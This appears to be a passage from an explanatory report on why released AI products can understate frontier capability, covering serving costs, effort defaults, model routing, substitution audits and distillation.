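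A provider can also store the parameters less precisely. Rounding each one from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to read by three quarters. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that this lowers the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second. Rounding makes the served model a less faithful copy of the original, so it would tend to make users underestimate the original. Erdil's calculation doesn't cover the quality of the answers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this bias. Low precision alone doesn't prove that a product is degraded, since a model may use 4-bit parameters from the start, as Epoch AI's figures assume for Kimi K2.6.

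Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, also raises costs, because the GPUs store intermediate results for every token of a conversation and have to read them all again before writing each new token. With Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the GPUs must read 36 gigabytes per new token in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Erdil calculates that this alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

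In July 2026, OpenAI cut the context limit of GPT-5.6 from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 to reduce usage, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). A cut like this hardly affects ordinary chats, since Epoch AI cites a large sample of commercial traffic in which the average query was about 6,000 tokens long. But a programmer using a model on a large codebase may find that it no longer takes the beginning into account, and may mistake a limit of the product for a limit of the model.

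### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

Reasoning effort can matter more than any of these settings, and OpenAI's o3 offers something close to a natural experiment. Before and after o3's release, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores for a preview that customers couldn't use. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores for the version that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025.

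| Version of o3 | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| Released, medium effort | 53% | $2.52 (on the harder ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released, low effort | 41% | $1.22 (on the harder ARC-AGI-2) |

The dollar figures are rough because the preview had no public price. ARC Prize later recalculated the preview's costs using the price of a different model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version of the test, gives figures of $200 and $20,000 instead. For comparison, ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

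The preview's two scores are directly comparable because they come from the same model. It used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle with 6 attempts and 57 million with 1,024 attempts, a 170-fold increase that raised its score by 12 points. The released version also gained 12 points between low and medium effort, but at only about twice the cost. The two versions of o3 are different models, so this is only suggestive, but it fits a pattern in which the first increases in effort are cheap and the last are extremely expensive. If so, a product that defaults to low effort loses the points that would be cheapest to provide.

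Serving costs explain some of the drop from 76% to 53%, but how much is unknown because the released o3 also differed from the preview in other ways. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the release was a different model with less computation available, and that it had tuned the release for chat and product use. The release also handled images, which the preview did not. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles but did not train the release on them directly. That training may have inflated the preview's score, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without it.

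Even customers willing to pay for the highest setting couldn't easily use it. At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warns against using this number because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% in December 2024, but Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* say that OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software, given it more computation, or used a different subset of the problems. Only the first two explanations would mean that customers were missing some of o3's ability. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026,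 according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page (2026), so results from 2025 aren't directly comparable with current ones.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was much weaker than the o3 described in headlines in December 2024, although OpenAI's researchers had lost no knowledge in between. The headlines described a version that was expensive to run, while the released version cost much less. This kind of difference is one reason observers expect too much of a launch.

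Extra computation helps only up to a point, however. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that the later runs solved few problems that earlier runs hadn't. It also ruled out the possibility that the model would solve many more with another 100 attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally, but they can't make it as capable as its successor.

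High scores still depend on generous settings in 2026. OpenAI reported a nearly perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test. ARC Prize independently confirmed a score of 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful setup (Fortune, 2026).

### Lowered defaults

Many people never change a default, so lowering it reduces the capability that most customers see. OpenAI did this after the launch of GPT-5, when it gave paying users a control for thinking time. It made a new Standard setting the default for everyone, and Plus subscribers had to select Extended to get their old default back. According to BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason*, OpenAI explained that customers sometimes found GPT-5 Thinking too slow. OpenAI kept Standard as the default for GPT-5.5 Thinking in 2026.

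The most detailed account by a provider is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2026 with the default effort set to high. Some users reported that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the effort, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored the old default on 7 April.

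When the same model ran at a lower level of effort, Anthropic's tests showed a slight loss in performance, while many customers perceived a serious one. Both may be right, because an average over many tasks can hide a large loss on the hardest ones, which programmers are likely to remember.

The complaints don't isolate the effect of effort, because two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring. From 26 March to 10 April, overlapping with the lower default, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, after restoring the old default, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. It removed the instruction four days later after finding that it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's tests and its staff's everyday use didn't reveal the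 problems at first, partly because employees often used a different build from the public one. Customers can therefore be right that a product has become worse even when the developer's benchmarks don't show it.

They would still have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic's models were getting worse. None of the three changes affected developers who used Opus 4.6 through the API. In the same period, Anthropic finished a stronger model, Opus 4.7, and released it on 16 April. When Anthropic gave both models the faulty code and the files around it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

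Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving chips for Mythos, its unreleased model. The company denied that either Mythos or a shortage of computing power was the reason for the lower default, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). It later added that medium effort helped customers get more out of their usage limits, which leaves a little room for doubt, because a company with spare chips would have less need for such limits. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work.

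It isn't always clear whether a change of default leaves users better or worse off. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that the default presets for some ChatGPT Work subscribers would include GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Terra is the model below Sol in OpenAI's range, but the medium setting gives it more time to think.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

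A company may be unable to offer a popular, profitable model to everyone because it has a limited number of chips at any given moment. If a new model needs ten times as much GPU time per answer, the same chips can serve a tenth as many requests. The company can still offer the model to a few people, since sending 1% of requests to it raises the total need for chips by 9%, but sending 10% raises it by 90%.

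"We have better models, and we just can't offer them," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5. He blamed a lack of capacity (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. Altman also said that OpenAI's API traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that the company was "out of GPUs", according to Gizmodo.

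Altman had an interest in saying so, because doing so made a disappointing launch look better and supported the case for the trillions of dollars he wanted to spend on data centres. The remark also leaves open how much better the other models were. But it is plausible, because the o3 preview had already shown that OpenAI could get far better results than its products delivered, though at a price per puzzle too high for any free service.

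The shortage has probably grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators suggest that demand grows about tenfold. At that rate of supply growth, a company would need nearly two years before it could offer everyone a model that costs ten times as much to run, even if demand stood still. The wait may be shorter because the cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling, by Epoch AI's estimate roughly five- to tenfold a year.

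Usage limits and price tiers determine who gets the expensive models. Anthropic has reduced its quotas during peak hours and rewarded customers for using its models at other times. OpenAI mainly sets ChatGPT users' access by plan. The table shows what it offered in ordinary chats in autumn 2026.

| ChatGPT plan | Model for quick answers | Highest setting available |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think, which also uses Luna |
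| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra |

Free users have unlimited text chats with Luna, which OpenAI can afford more easily because it is the cheapest model in its family. Plus subscribers can't select Extra High, the top effort level for GPT-6 Sol. When they use up their allowance for longer thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model, so a single conversation can involve more than one level of capability. A software router can also switch models without the user asking. People on the cheaper plans will underestimate the capability OpenAI sells, and free users will underestimate it most.

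Companies also ration chips between products. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. The app was using a significant amount of compute when all the frontier companies were short of it for both research and products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute in its statement to Engadget. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), and OpenAI said that choosing carefully where to use its compute would let it serve businesses and developers more efficiently.

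Scarce chips were probably not the only reason OpenAI closed Sora. The app's downloads had fallen 45% by January, and OpenAI would have had less reason to close a growing app. But the closure is weak evidence about whether video models had stopped improving. The Sora team moved to research on simulating the physical world for robotics. OpenAI had also completed initial development of Spud, its next major family of language models, by the time it told employees about the closure.

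AI companies can also shift chips towards serving customers. At the August dinner, Altman also said that most of what OpenAI was building at that point was for inference (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI was profitable on inference and lost money because of training. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily removed a five-hour usage limit for paying subscribers, and efficiency improvements gave them about 10% more use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

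When OpenAI moves chips from research to ChatGPT, the current product improves or allows more use, but the next model takes longer to train. Users would then see a smaller gap between the product and the frontier, partly because the frontier was advancing more slowly. If the next launch disappointed, the chip shortage would no longer be a reason to ignore it, because the lack of research computing would have slowed the company's actual progress.

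### What full-effort testing corrects

Testing the best released model at full effort removes most of the biases in this section. A tester who pays for API access can choose the largest model on sale, set effort to its maximum and use the full context window, so defaults and subscription tiers don't affect the results. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid most of these biases for the same reason. Numerical precision is an exception, because testers can only use the version of the model that the provider serves.

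A customer could always go beyond a provider's maximum effort setting, though, by paying for more attempts. The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of "refinement loops", programs that repeatedly improve a candidate solution to a single puzzle. Because accuracy can rise with spending on such methods, ARC Prize wants every benchmark score reported with its cost. The same released model might score 60% for a dollar and 80% for a thousand dollars.

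Outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, however much they spend. In August 2025, someone could have run GPT-5 at its highest setting hundreds of times on every problem without learning anything directly about the better models that Altman said OpenAI couldn't afford to offer.

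## Routing between models

A router is software that decides which model, or how much reasoning effort, each request receives. Providers use routers to save scarce compute, since most requests don't need the most expensive model. Testers who choose the model and effort by hand know what produced each answer, but since August 2025 many ChatGPT users have not known, because a router has chosen for them. If they judge the most expensive model by the answers they get, they may be judging a cheaper one.

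### How a router chooses

A router reads each request before any model answers it. It estimates how difficult the request is, predicts each model's chance of answering it well, and picks the cheapest model whose chance is high enough:

chosen model = cheapest model m with p(m, x) ≥ τ

Here p(m, x) is the predicted probability that model m gives a good answer to request x, and τ is a threshold that the provider sets. Suppose a small model has a 60% chance of answering a request well and a large model has a 90% chance. With τ at 0.8, the request goes to the large model. If the provider lowers τ to 0.5, the request goes to the small model instead. The user's chance of a good answer then falls from 90% to 60%, even though neither model has changed.

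In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between a strong model and a weak one. The routers predict the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. If that probability is at least a threshold α, the strong model answers. Otherwise the weak one does, so a higher α saves more money. The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes were spread too thinly across 64 models, so the researchers added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700.

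They tested the routers with GPT-4 as the strong model, at $24.70 per million tokens, and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, at $0.24. The table shows how the best router did on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions that a language model grades out of 10. The scores of 8.3 and 9.1 and the two middle costs are calculated from the paper's other figures, assuming all requests are about equally long.

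| Setting | Requests sent to GPT-4 | MT Bench score | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Mixtral | 0% | 8.3 | $0.24 |
| Router, high threshold | 13% | 8.8 | $3.52 |
| Router, lower threshold | 31% | 9.1 | $7.90 |
| Always GPT-4 | 100% | 9.3 | $24.70 |

The router's score of 8.8 is 95% of GPT-4's, but Mixtral alone gets 89%, so the router recovers only half of the difference between the two models. The paper's headline saving of 3.66 times is relative to a router that assigns requests at random, which has to send 49% of them to GPT-4 to reach the same score. Compared with using GPT-4 for everything, the bill falls to about a seventh. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the share of requests sent to the strong model doesn't determine the dollar saving by itself, because the saving also depends on the two models' prices.

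The routers did less well on exam questions and school mathematics. On both tests, recovering half the difference between the models required sending about a third of requests to GPT-4, and random assignment would have needed only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many. Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes were barely better than random, and some were worse, probably because the test questions had little in common with what Arena visitors had typed. A router may therefore be least reliable on the trick questions and obscure puzzles that some people use to try out a new product.

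Newer routers choose the reasoning effort as well as the model. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts the quality Q that each model would reach at several levels of cost C, and picks the combination with the highest score:

S = (1 − λ)Q − λC

The weight λ sets how much saving money matters. In an invented example, a small model using extra reasoning has a predicted quality of 0.7 at a cost of 0.2, and a large model has 0.85 at a cost of 1. With λ at 0.1, their scores are 0.61 and 0.67, so the large model answers. With λ at 0.3, the scores are 0.43 and 0.30, so the small model answers. A provider that runs short of chips can move many requests to smaller models by raising λ.

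A product that routes between models can do better than any single model in it if the models have different strengths. *LLMRouter* (2026) compared a range of routers and found that always calling the largest model cost the most but gave only mediocre results. Trained routers did better because smaller models solved many of the questions that the largest one failed. If one model is better at nearly everything, routing can save money but will improve quality little.

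### What a user of a routed product sees

Suppose a strong model answers 85% of hard questions correctly and a weak model answers 50%. If a share s of the hard questions reaches the strong model, the user sees

accuracy = s × 85% + (1 − s) × 50%

Consider​ing a strong model that answers 85% of hard questions correctly and a weak model that answers 50%, users see 74.5% accuracy if 70% of hard questions go to the strong model. They see 53.5% if only 10% do, even though neither model has changed. Someone who observes the 53.5% can't work out the strong model's accuracy without knowing the share of hard questions it receives, which providers rarely publish.

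The mixture can also hide progress. If the company improves its strong model from 85% to 95% accuracy, users who have 10% of their queries sent to that model get answers that are one percentage point more accurate overall. Users with a 70% share would gain seven points, but if the company cuts their share to 54% at the same time, their overall accuracy stays almost the same.

Individual impressions vary even more than these averages. If 10% of hard questions go to the strong model, a person who asks ten of them has a 35% chance of never reaching it. Two reviewers could test the same product on the same afternoon, and only one of them might get answers from the model featured in the launch.

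The formula assumes that the router picks among hard questions at random. A good router does better because it sends the strong model the questions that the weak one would fail. If the strong model can solve everything the weak one can, a perfect router could send the strong model only half of the hard questions and still reach the full 85%, compared with 67.5% if that half were chosen at random. A router can also do worse than random. One of the *RouteLLM* routers, trained only on the Arena votes, had to send 78% of the MT Bench questions to GPT-4 to recover half the difference in quality, while random assignment needed 49%.

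### The router in the GPT-5 launch

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a particular model had to find it in a confusing menu. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman presented automatic routing to the press as the solution. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them in real time. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Only the last signal measures capability directly. If people prefer a quick answer to a slightly better one, a router trained on their preferences may learn to use the fast model more.

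In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" covered a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, a reasoning model that succeeded o3, and a mini version of each that took over when a user reached a usage limit. Developers who used the API could call the reasoning model directly, so ChatGPT's router did not affect their results.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and complaints began at once. The next day, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of the launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the full post, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), he also promised changes to the router's "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often. A decision boundary is the kind of threshold that τ and α stand for above, so OpenAI was changing the mixture a day after the launch. Altman also promised to show users which model was answering, make it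 easier to turn on thinking by hand, and let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

Altman had an interest in blaming a temporary fault, and he gave no figures for how long it lasted or how many requests it affected. A fault on one day also can't explain disappointment a week later. But his explanation is plausible. Even if the router's only error was to send every request to the fast model, people with hard questions would have been getting answers from GPT-4o's successor and comparing them with the results OpenAI had advertised for o3's successor.

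OpenAI soon gave users back some control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported three manual settings and the return of GPT-4o, though Altman expected most people to stay on Auto.

Altman also revealed how few people had been using reasoning models at all. In a post of 10 August that Willison quotes, Altman gave the share of users who used one on a given day:

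| ChatGPT plan | Before GPT-5 | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

On an ordinary day before the launch, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model, although their plan included o3. The figures are shares of users, not of questions, so they don't give the share s in the formula. The later figures also come from the first days of a heavily promoted launch, when more people than usual were probably testing hard problems.

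These numbers may help explain why reactions to GPT-5 differed so much. Someone who had only used GPT-4o might have used a reasoning model for the first time because the router switched to it. Someone who had always selected o3 could get a worse answer than before whenever the router chose the fast model. Both would attribute their experience to GPT-5.

### From automatic switching to a slider

In the months after the launch, OpenAI also used the router for safety. It sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025, after training GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations equally well, OpenAI began sending them to Instant because that model was faster. In these cases, the router's choice had little to do with the difficulty of the question.

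On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as a way to save money. OpenAI said in a note, which Devicebase reproduces, that it wanted to maximise choice, since these users could still select Thinking themselves. Altman's figures from August suggest that few would. The same note announced GPT-5.2, whose Pro version kept pace with the frontier trend. OpenAI therefore released a more capable model on the same day that it made free users' hard questions less likely to receive any extended reasoning. A free user who found ChatGPT worse at such questions that week could have been right, but this would not have shown whether OpenAI's best models were improving.

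Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. They could also select a thinking setting by hand, but this didn't guarantee a fixed amount of thinking. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which subscribers had chosen to get longer thinking, and didn't restore it until 4 February.

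Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) records that OpenAI moved automatic switching into a configuration menu in March. A day later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These users couldn't select the model from the menu and used it only when ChatGPT switched them to it. During the GPT-5.5 period, the Instant setting could still send a request to Thinking, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show the switch if the reasoning was brief.

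OpenAI wrote in the system card that it planned to combine quick answers and deeper reasoning in a single model. It did so for Plus and Pro users in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol took over both jobs, with a slider to set how much it thought. OpenAI wanted moving up the slider to feel like giving the same model more time rather than switching to another one. On 14 September, it retired automatic switching to Thinking for both plans, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Typing "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on these plans, although the system card gave a similar phrase as an example of a request that the router would act on.

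The mixture remains in ChatGPT, but on the main personal plans it now depends mostly on what the user chooses. People who leave the slider at Instant get quick answers however hard their questions are. Reaching a usage limit can still switch a user to another model, and during a gradual release such as GPT-6.2's, two subscribers with the same setting may temporarily get different models.

### Undisclosed substitution

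OpenAI told users that it was routing their requests, but a provider could also swap models without saying so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?: Auditing Model Substitution in LLM APIs* (2025) defines the problem as a company advertising one model, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and serving another, such as the 8-billion version. An auditor who can see only the text of the answers has to detect the swap without accusing honest providers, even if a dishonest one takes countermeasures.

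Swapping in a different model is especially hard to detect when the provider does it for only some requests. No single answer reveals the swap, and honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by checking how probable each answer is under the advertised model at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. An answer from a different model tends to remain improbable at every temperature.

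The evaluation used 143,955 responses from 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and from seven services running six substitute models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Competing tests that allowed for the same range of honest configurations never detected a substitution of that size with 200 requests.

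In those 13 settings, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.69/0.069 = 10 in favour of substitution. If one provider in twenty cheats in this way, a single positive result raises the probability that a particular provider is cheating from 5% to about 34%, which is enough to justify a second test but not an accusation. A negative result cuts the odds of cheating to a third of their previous value or less, which is reassuring but far from proof that the provider is honest.

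A test like this is also limited because someone has to calculate how probable the answers are under the advertised model. Anyone with enough hardware can do that for an open-weight model, but not for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of such services usually see a fixed user interface, check answers after the fact, and control neither the sampling settings nor the internal logs. The paper proposes verifying the model's identity from the reasoning summaries that some services display. None of these experiments measures how often providers cheat. In *API-TAIL*, for instance, the researchers chose the substitute models themselves.

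### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Requests can also go to the wrong place by accident. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs, one of which misrouted some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for conversations of up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) says that this bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests for Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

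The mixture formula shows why an error like this is hard to notice. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 85% of tasks and every misrouted request fails, which is surely too pessimistic. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the success rate would be 84.3%, a drop too small for most benchmarks to detect. With 16% misrouted, it would be 71%, which many users would notice. Users affected early on could therefore have been right that their own sessions had got worse, even while Anthropic's averages looked normal.

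Anthropic had complete access to its own servers but didn't report identifying the causes until 12 September, in the incident log *Model output quality* (2025). An outside audit designed to catch 10% substitution would probably have missed the error for most of that time. Outsiders would find it just as hard to check Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, although the company's detailed account of its mistakes makes the statement more credible.

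### Judging the product and judging the frontier

Some people reply, correctly, that a router is part of the product, so it's fair to judge the product by what the router does. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT should count every answer, whichever model wrote it, and a company that releases a bad router deserves bad reviews.

The same reviews are much weaker evidence about the capability frontier, because a bad router can make a launch weak whether or not the best models are improving. In the earlier worked example, a cheap product had a 0.9 chance of disappointing if progress had stalled and a 0.6 chance if it was on trend. If observers learn that the router was broken, the 0.6 might rise to 0.85. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 1.5 to 1.06, and a weak launch would raise an observer's probability of a stall from 20% to only 21%.

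How well a company's router works is poor evidence about the largest model it can build. A critic could argue that predicting which questions a model will fail is difficult, so a company with very capable AI should be good at it. But a router has to be a small program that runs almost instantly and costs next to nothing, or it would defeat its purpose. The most expensive router that Ong and colleagues tested added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating an answer with GPT-4.

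Routing also can't explain disappointing results when the user bypassed the router. Paying subscribers could select GPT-5 Thinking from the menu as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and developers could call it through the API. If they gave it hard problems and were still disappointed, they were judging the reasoning model itself.

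## Distillation and larger models that are not sold

Someone who picks the best model in the menu and sets it to maximum effort may still be testing a small model trained to imitate a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and costs more to run, and customers may never get to use it. How much can be inferred about the teacher from a student's poor performance depends on which of the teacher's abilities the student learned in training.

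### How a teacher trains a student

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the token that came next in a text. If the text reads "She poured herself a cup of tea", the right answer after "of" is "tea", and every other token counts as wrong. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities, which might be 60% for "tea", 30% for "coffee" and 10% for everything else. The student learns that "coffee" was also a good guess, which it couldn't have learned from that sentence alone.

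The training algorithm adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss:

distillation loss = −Σ T(a) × log S(a)

Here T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A student that gives 40% to "tea", 20% to "coffee" and 40% to the rest has a loss of 1.12, if we treat the rest as a single token. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's percentages match the teacher's. Developers often combine this with ordinary training:

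total loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss

A higher α makes the student rely more on the teacher and less on the original text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found that learning from both generally worked better than only imitating the teacher, and that weaker teachers needed a lower α.

A simpler method uses only the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers many questions, the developer can throw out the wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. The score is log T − log S, where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student gave the token, so the student earns a positive reward when the teacher's probability is higher. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao,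 Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use this variant in the later stages of training.

### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on real text, where lower is better, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

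student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^p + B/D^q)^r

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the amount of text it trains on. A, B, p, q and r are fitted constants. The term after the plus sign measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a large, well-trained student comes close to its teacher.

The factor g rises as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first, the teacher's improvement outweighs the poorer imitation, but past a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Larger students reach that point only with better teachers. The formula is only an approximation, since some students in the experiments beat their teachers, which would be impossible if the added term were always positive.

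In 2026, Lu and Liu paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student model with 24 teachers. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the relative improvement in that average with some of the teachers.

| Text the teacher trained on | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
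| 80 billion tokens | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 300 billion tokens | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The largest teacher became less useful as it trained for longer, although its own scores kept rising. After training on 300 billion tokens, it helped the student less than a teacher of the student's own size did. Even in the best case, the student's score rose by less than two percentage points, and benchmark averages like these are noisy, so the table is stronger evidence that the benefits level off than that they reverse.

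Bao and colleagues found a similar limit when they distilled mathematical skill between models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger teacher generally helped only until it was about as large as the student. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did best with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8%, and dropped to 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher. *KDFP* (2026) likewise reports that replacing a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter one mostly did not help.

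There is at least one counterexample. In *ForkLeft* (2026), every stronger teacher produced a larger gain, and the trend hadn't flattened at the strongest one. But the students were diffusion models, which don't write strictly one token after another. The strongest teacher also used only about 3 billion parameters per token, so a larger one might still have hit a limit.

These experiments are all far smaller than commercial training runs. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the scaling laws describe students that learn from ordinary text early in their training, so they may not apply to reasoning models. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), an industrial study of recommendation systems, between 61% and 73% of the teachers' gains from scaling carried over to the students. If the same were true of chatbots, a 9-point gain for the teacher on the Epoch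 Capabilities Index would produce a gain of about 6 points for the product.

A developer's largest model can improve a lot while the product distilled from it improves only a little. This makes weak launches more likely even when progress is on trend. It doesn't explain a product that gets worse, because if a new teacher model is too strong for the student, the developer can distill from the old one instead.

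### Why a developer might not sell its largest model

A very large model is expensive to serve, but to train a smaller student model, it only has to write each training example once. Suppose, with invented prices, that the large model costs $10 per million tokens to run and the student costs $1. Serving customers 100 trillion tokens would cost $1 billion with the large model and $100 million with the student. Having the large model write a trillion tokens of training data would add $10 million. Even after paying to train the student, the company could charge far less for a somewhat worse product and still make more money.

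Selling the large model would also let rivals train their own models on its answers. If the company sells only the student model, that is all rivals can imitate. A doctoral student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gave both reasons for expecting companies to keep their best models private.

Busbridge and colleagues calculated that a developer who wants just one small model, and has no teacher yet, should spend the whole budget on training the small model directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, trains several students or has other uses, such as internal research. Even then, a company can distil its largest model and also sell it at a high price to a few customers, as OpenAI does with its most expensive ChatGPT plans.

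In a January 2025 online comment about OpenAI's o1, the writer Gwern Branwen went further, arguing that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successors. A reasoning model may try many wrong approaches before it finds the right answer. The developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the cleaned-up solution, so that it needs less searching to solve similar problems. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold the expensive o1-pro at all. Gwern's precedent was DeepMind's Go programs, which became superhuman and needed little compute to run after a long training process that outsiders never saw. If language models followed the same path, the public might see only the more efficient successors of models that never left the lab.

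Gwern had no inside knowledge and presented this as an attempt to work out what people at OpenAI were thinking. The method also needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics and programming often provide one, but there is no simple way to check whether a book summary is good. And OpenAI later sold o3 and the more expensive o3-pro, so it didn't keep its best reasoning models entirely to itself.

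### The Claude 3.5 Opus rumour

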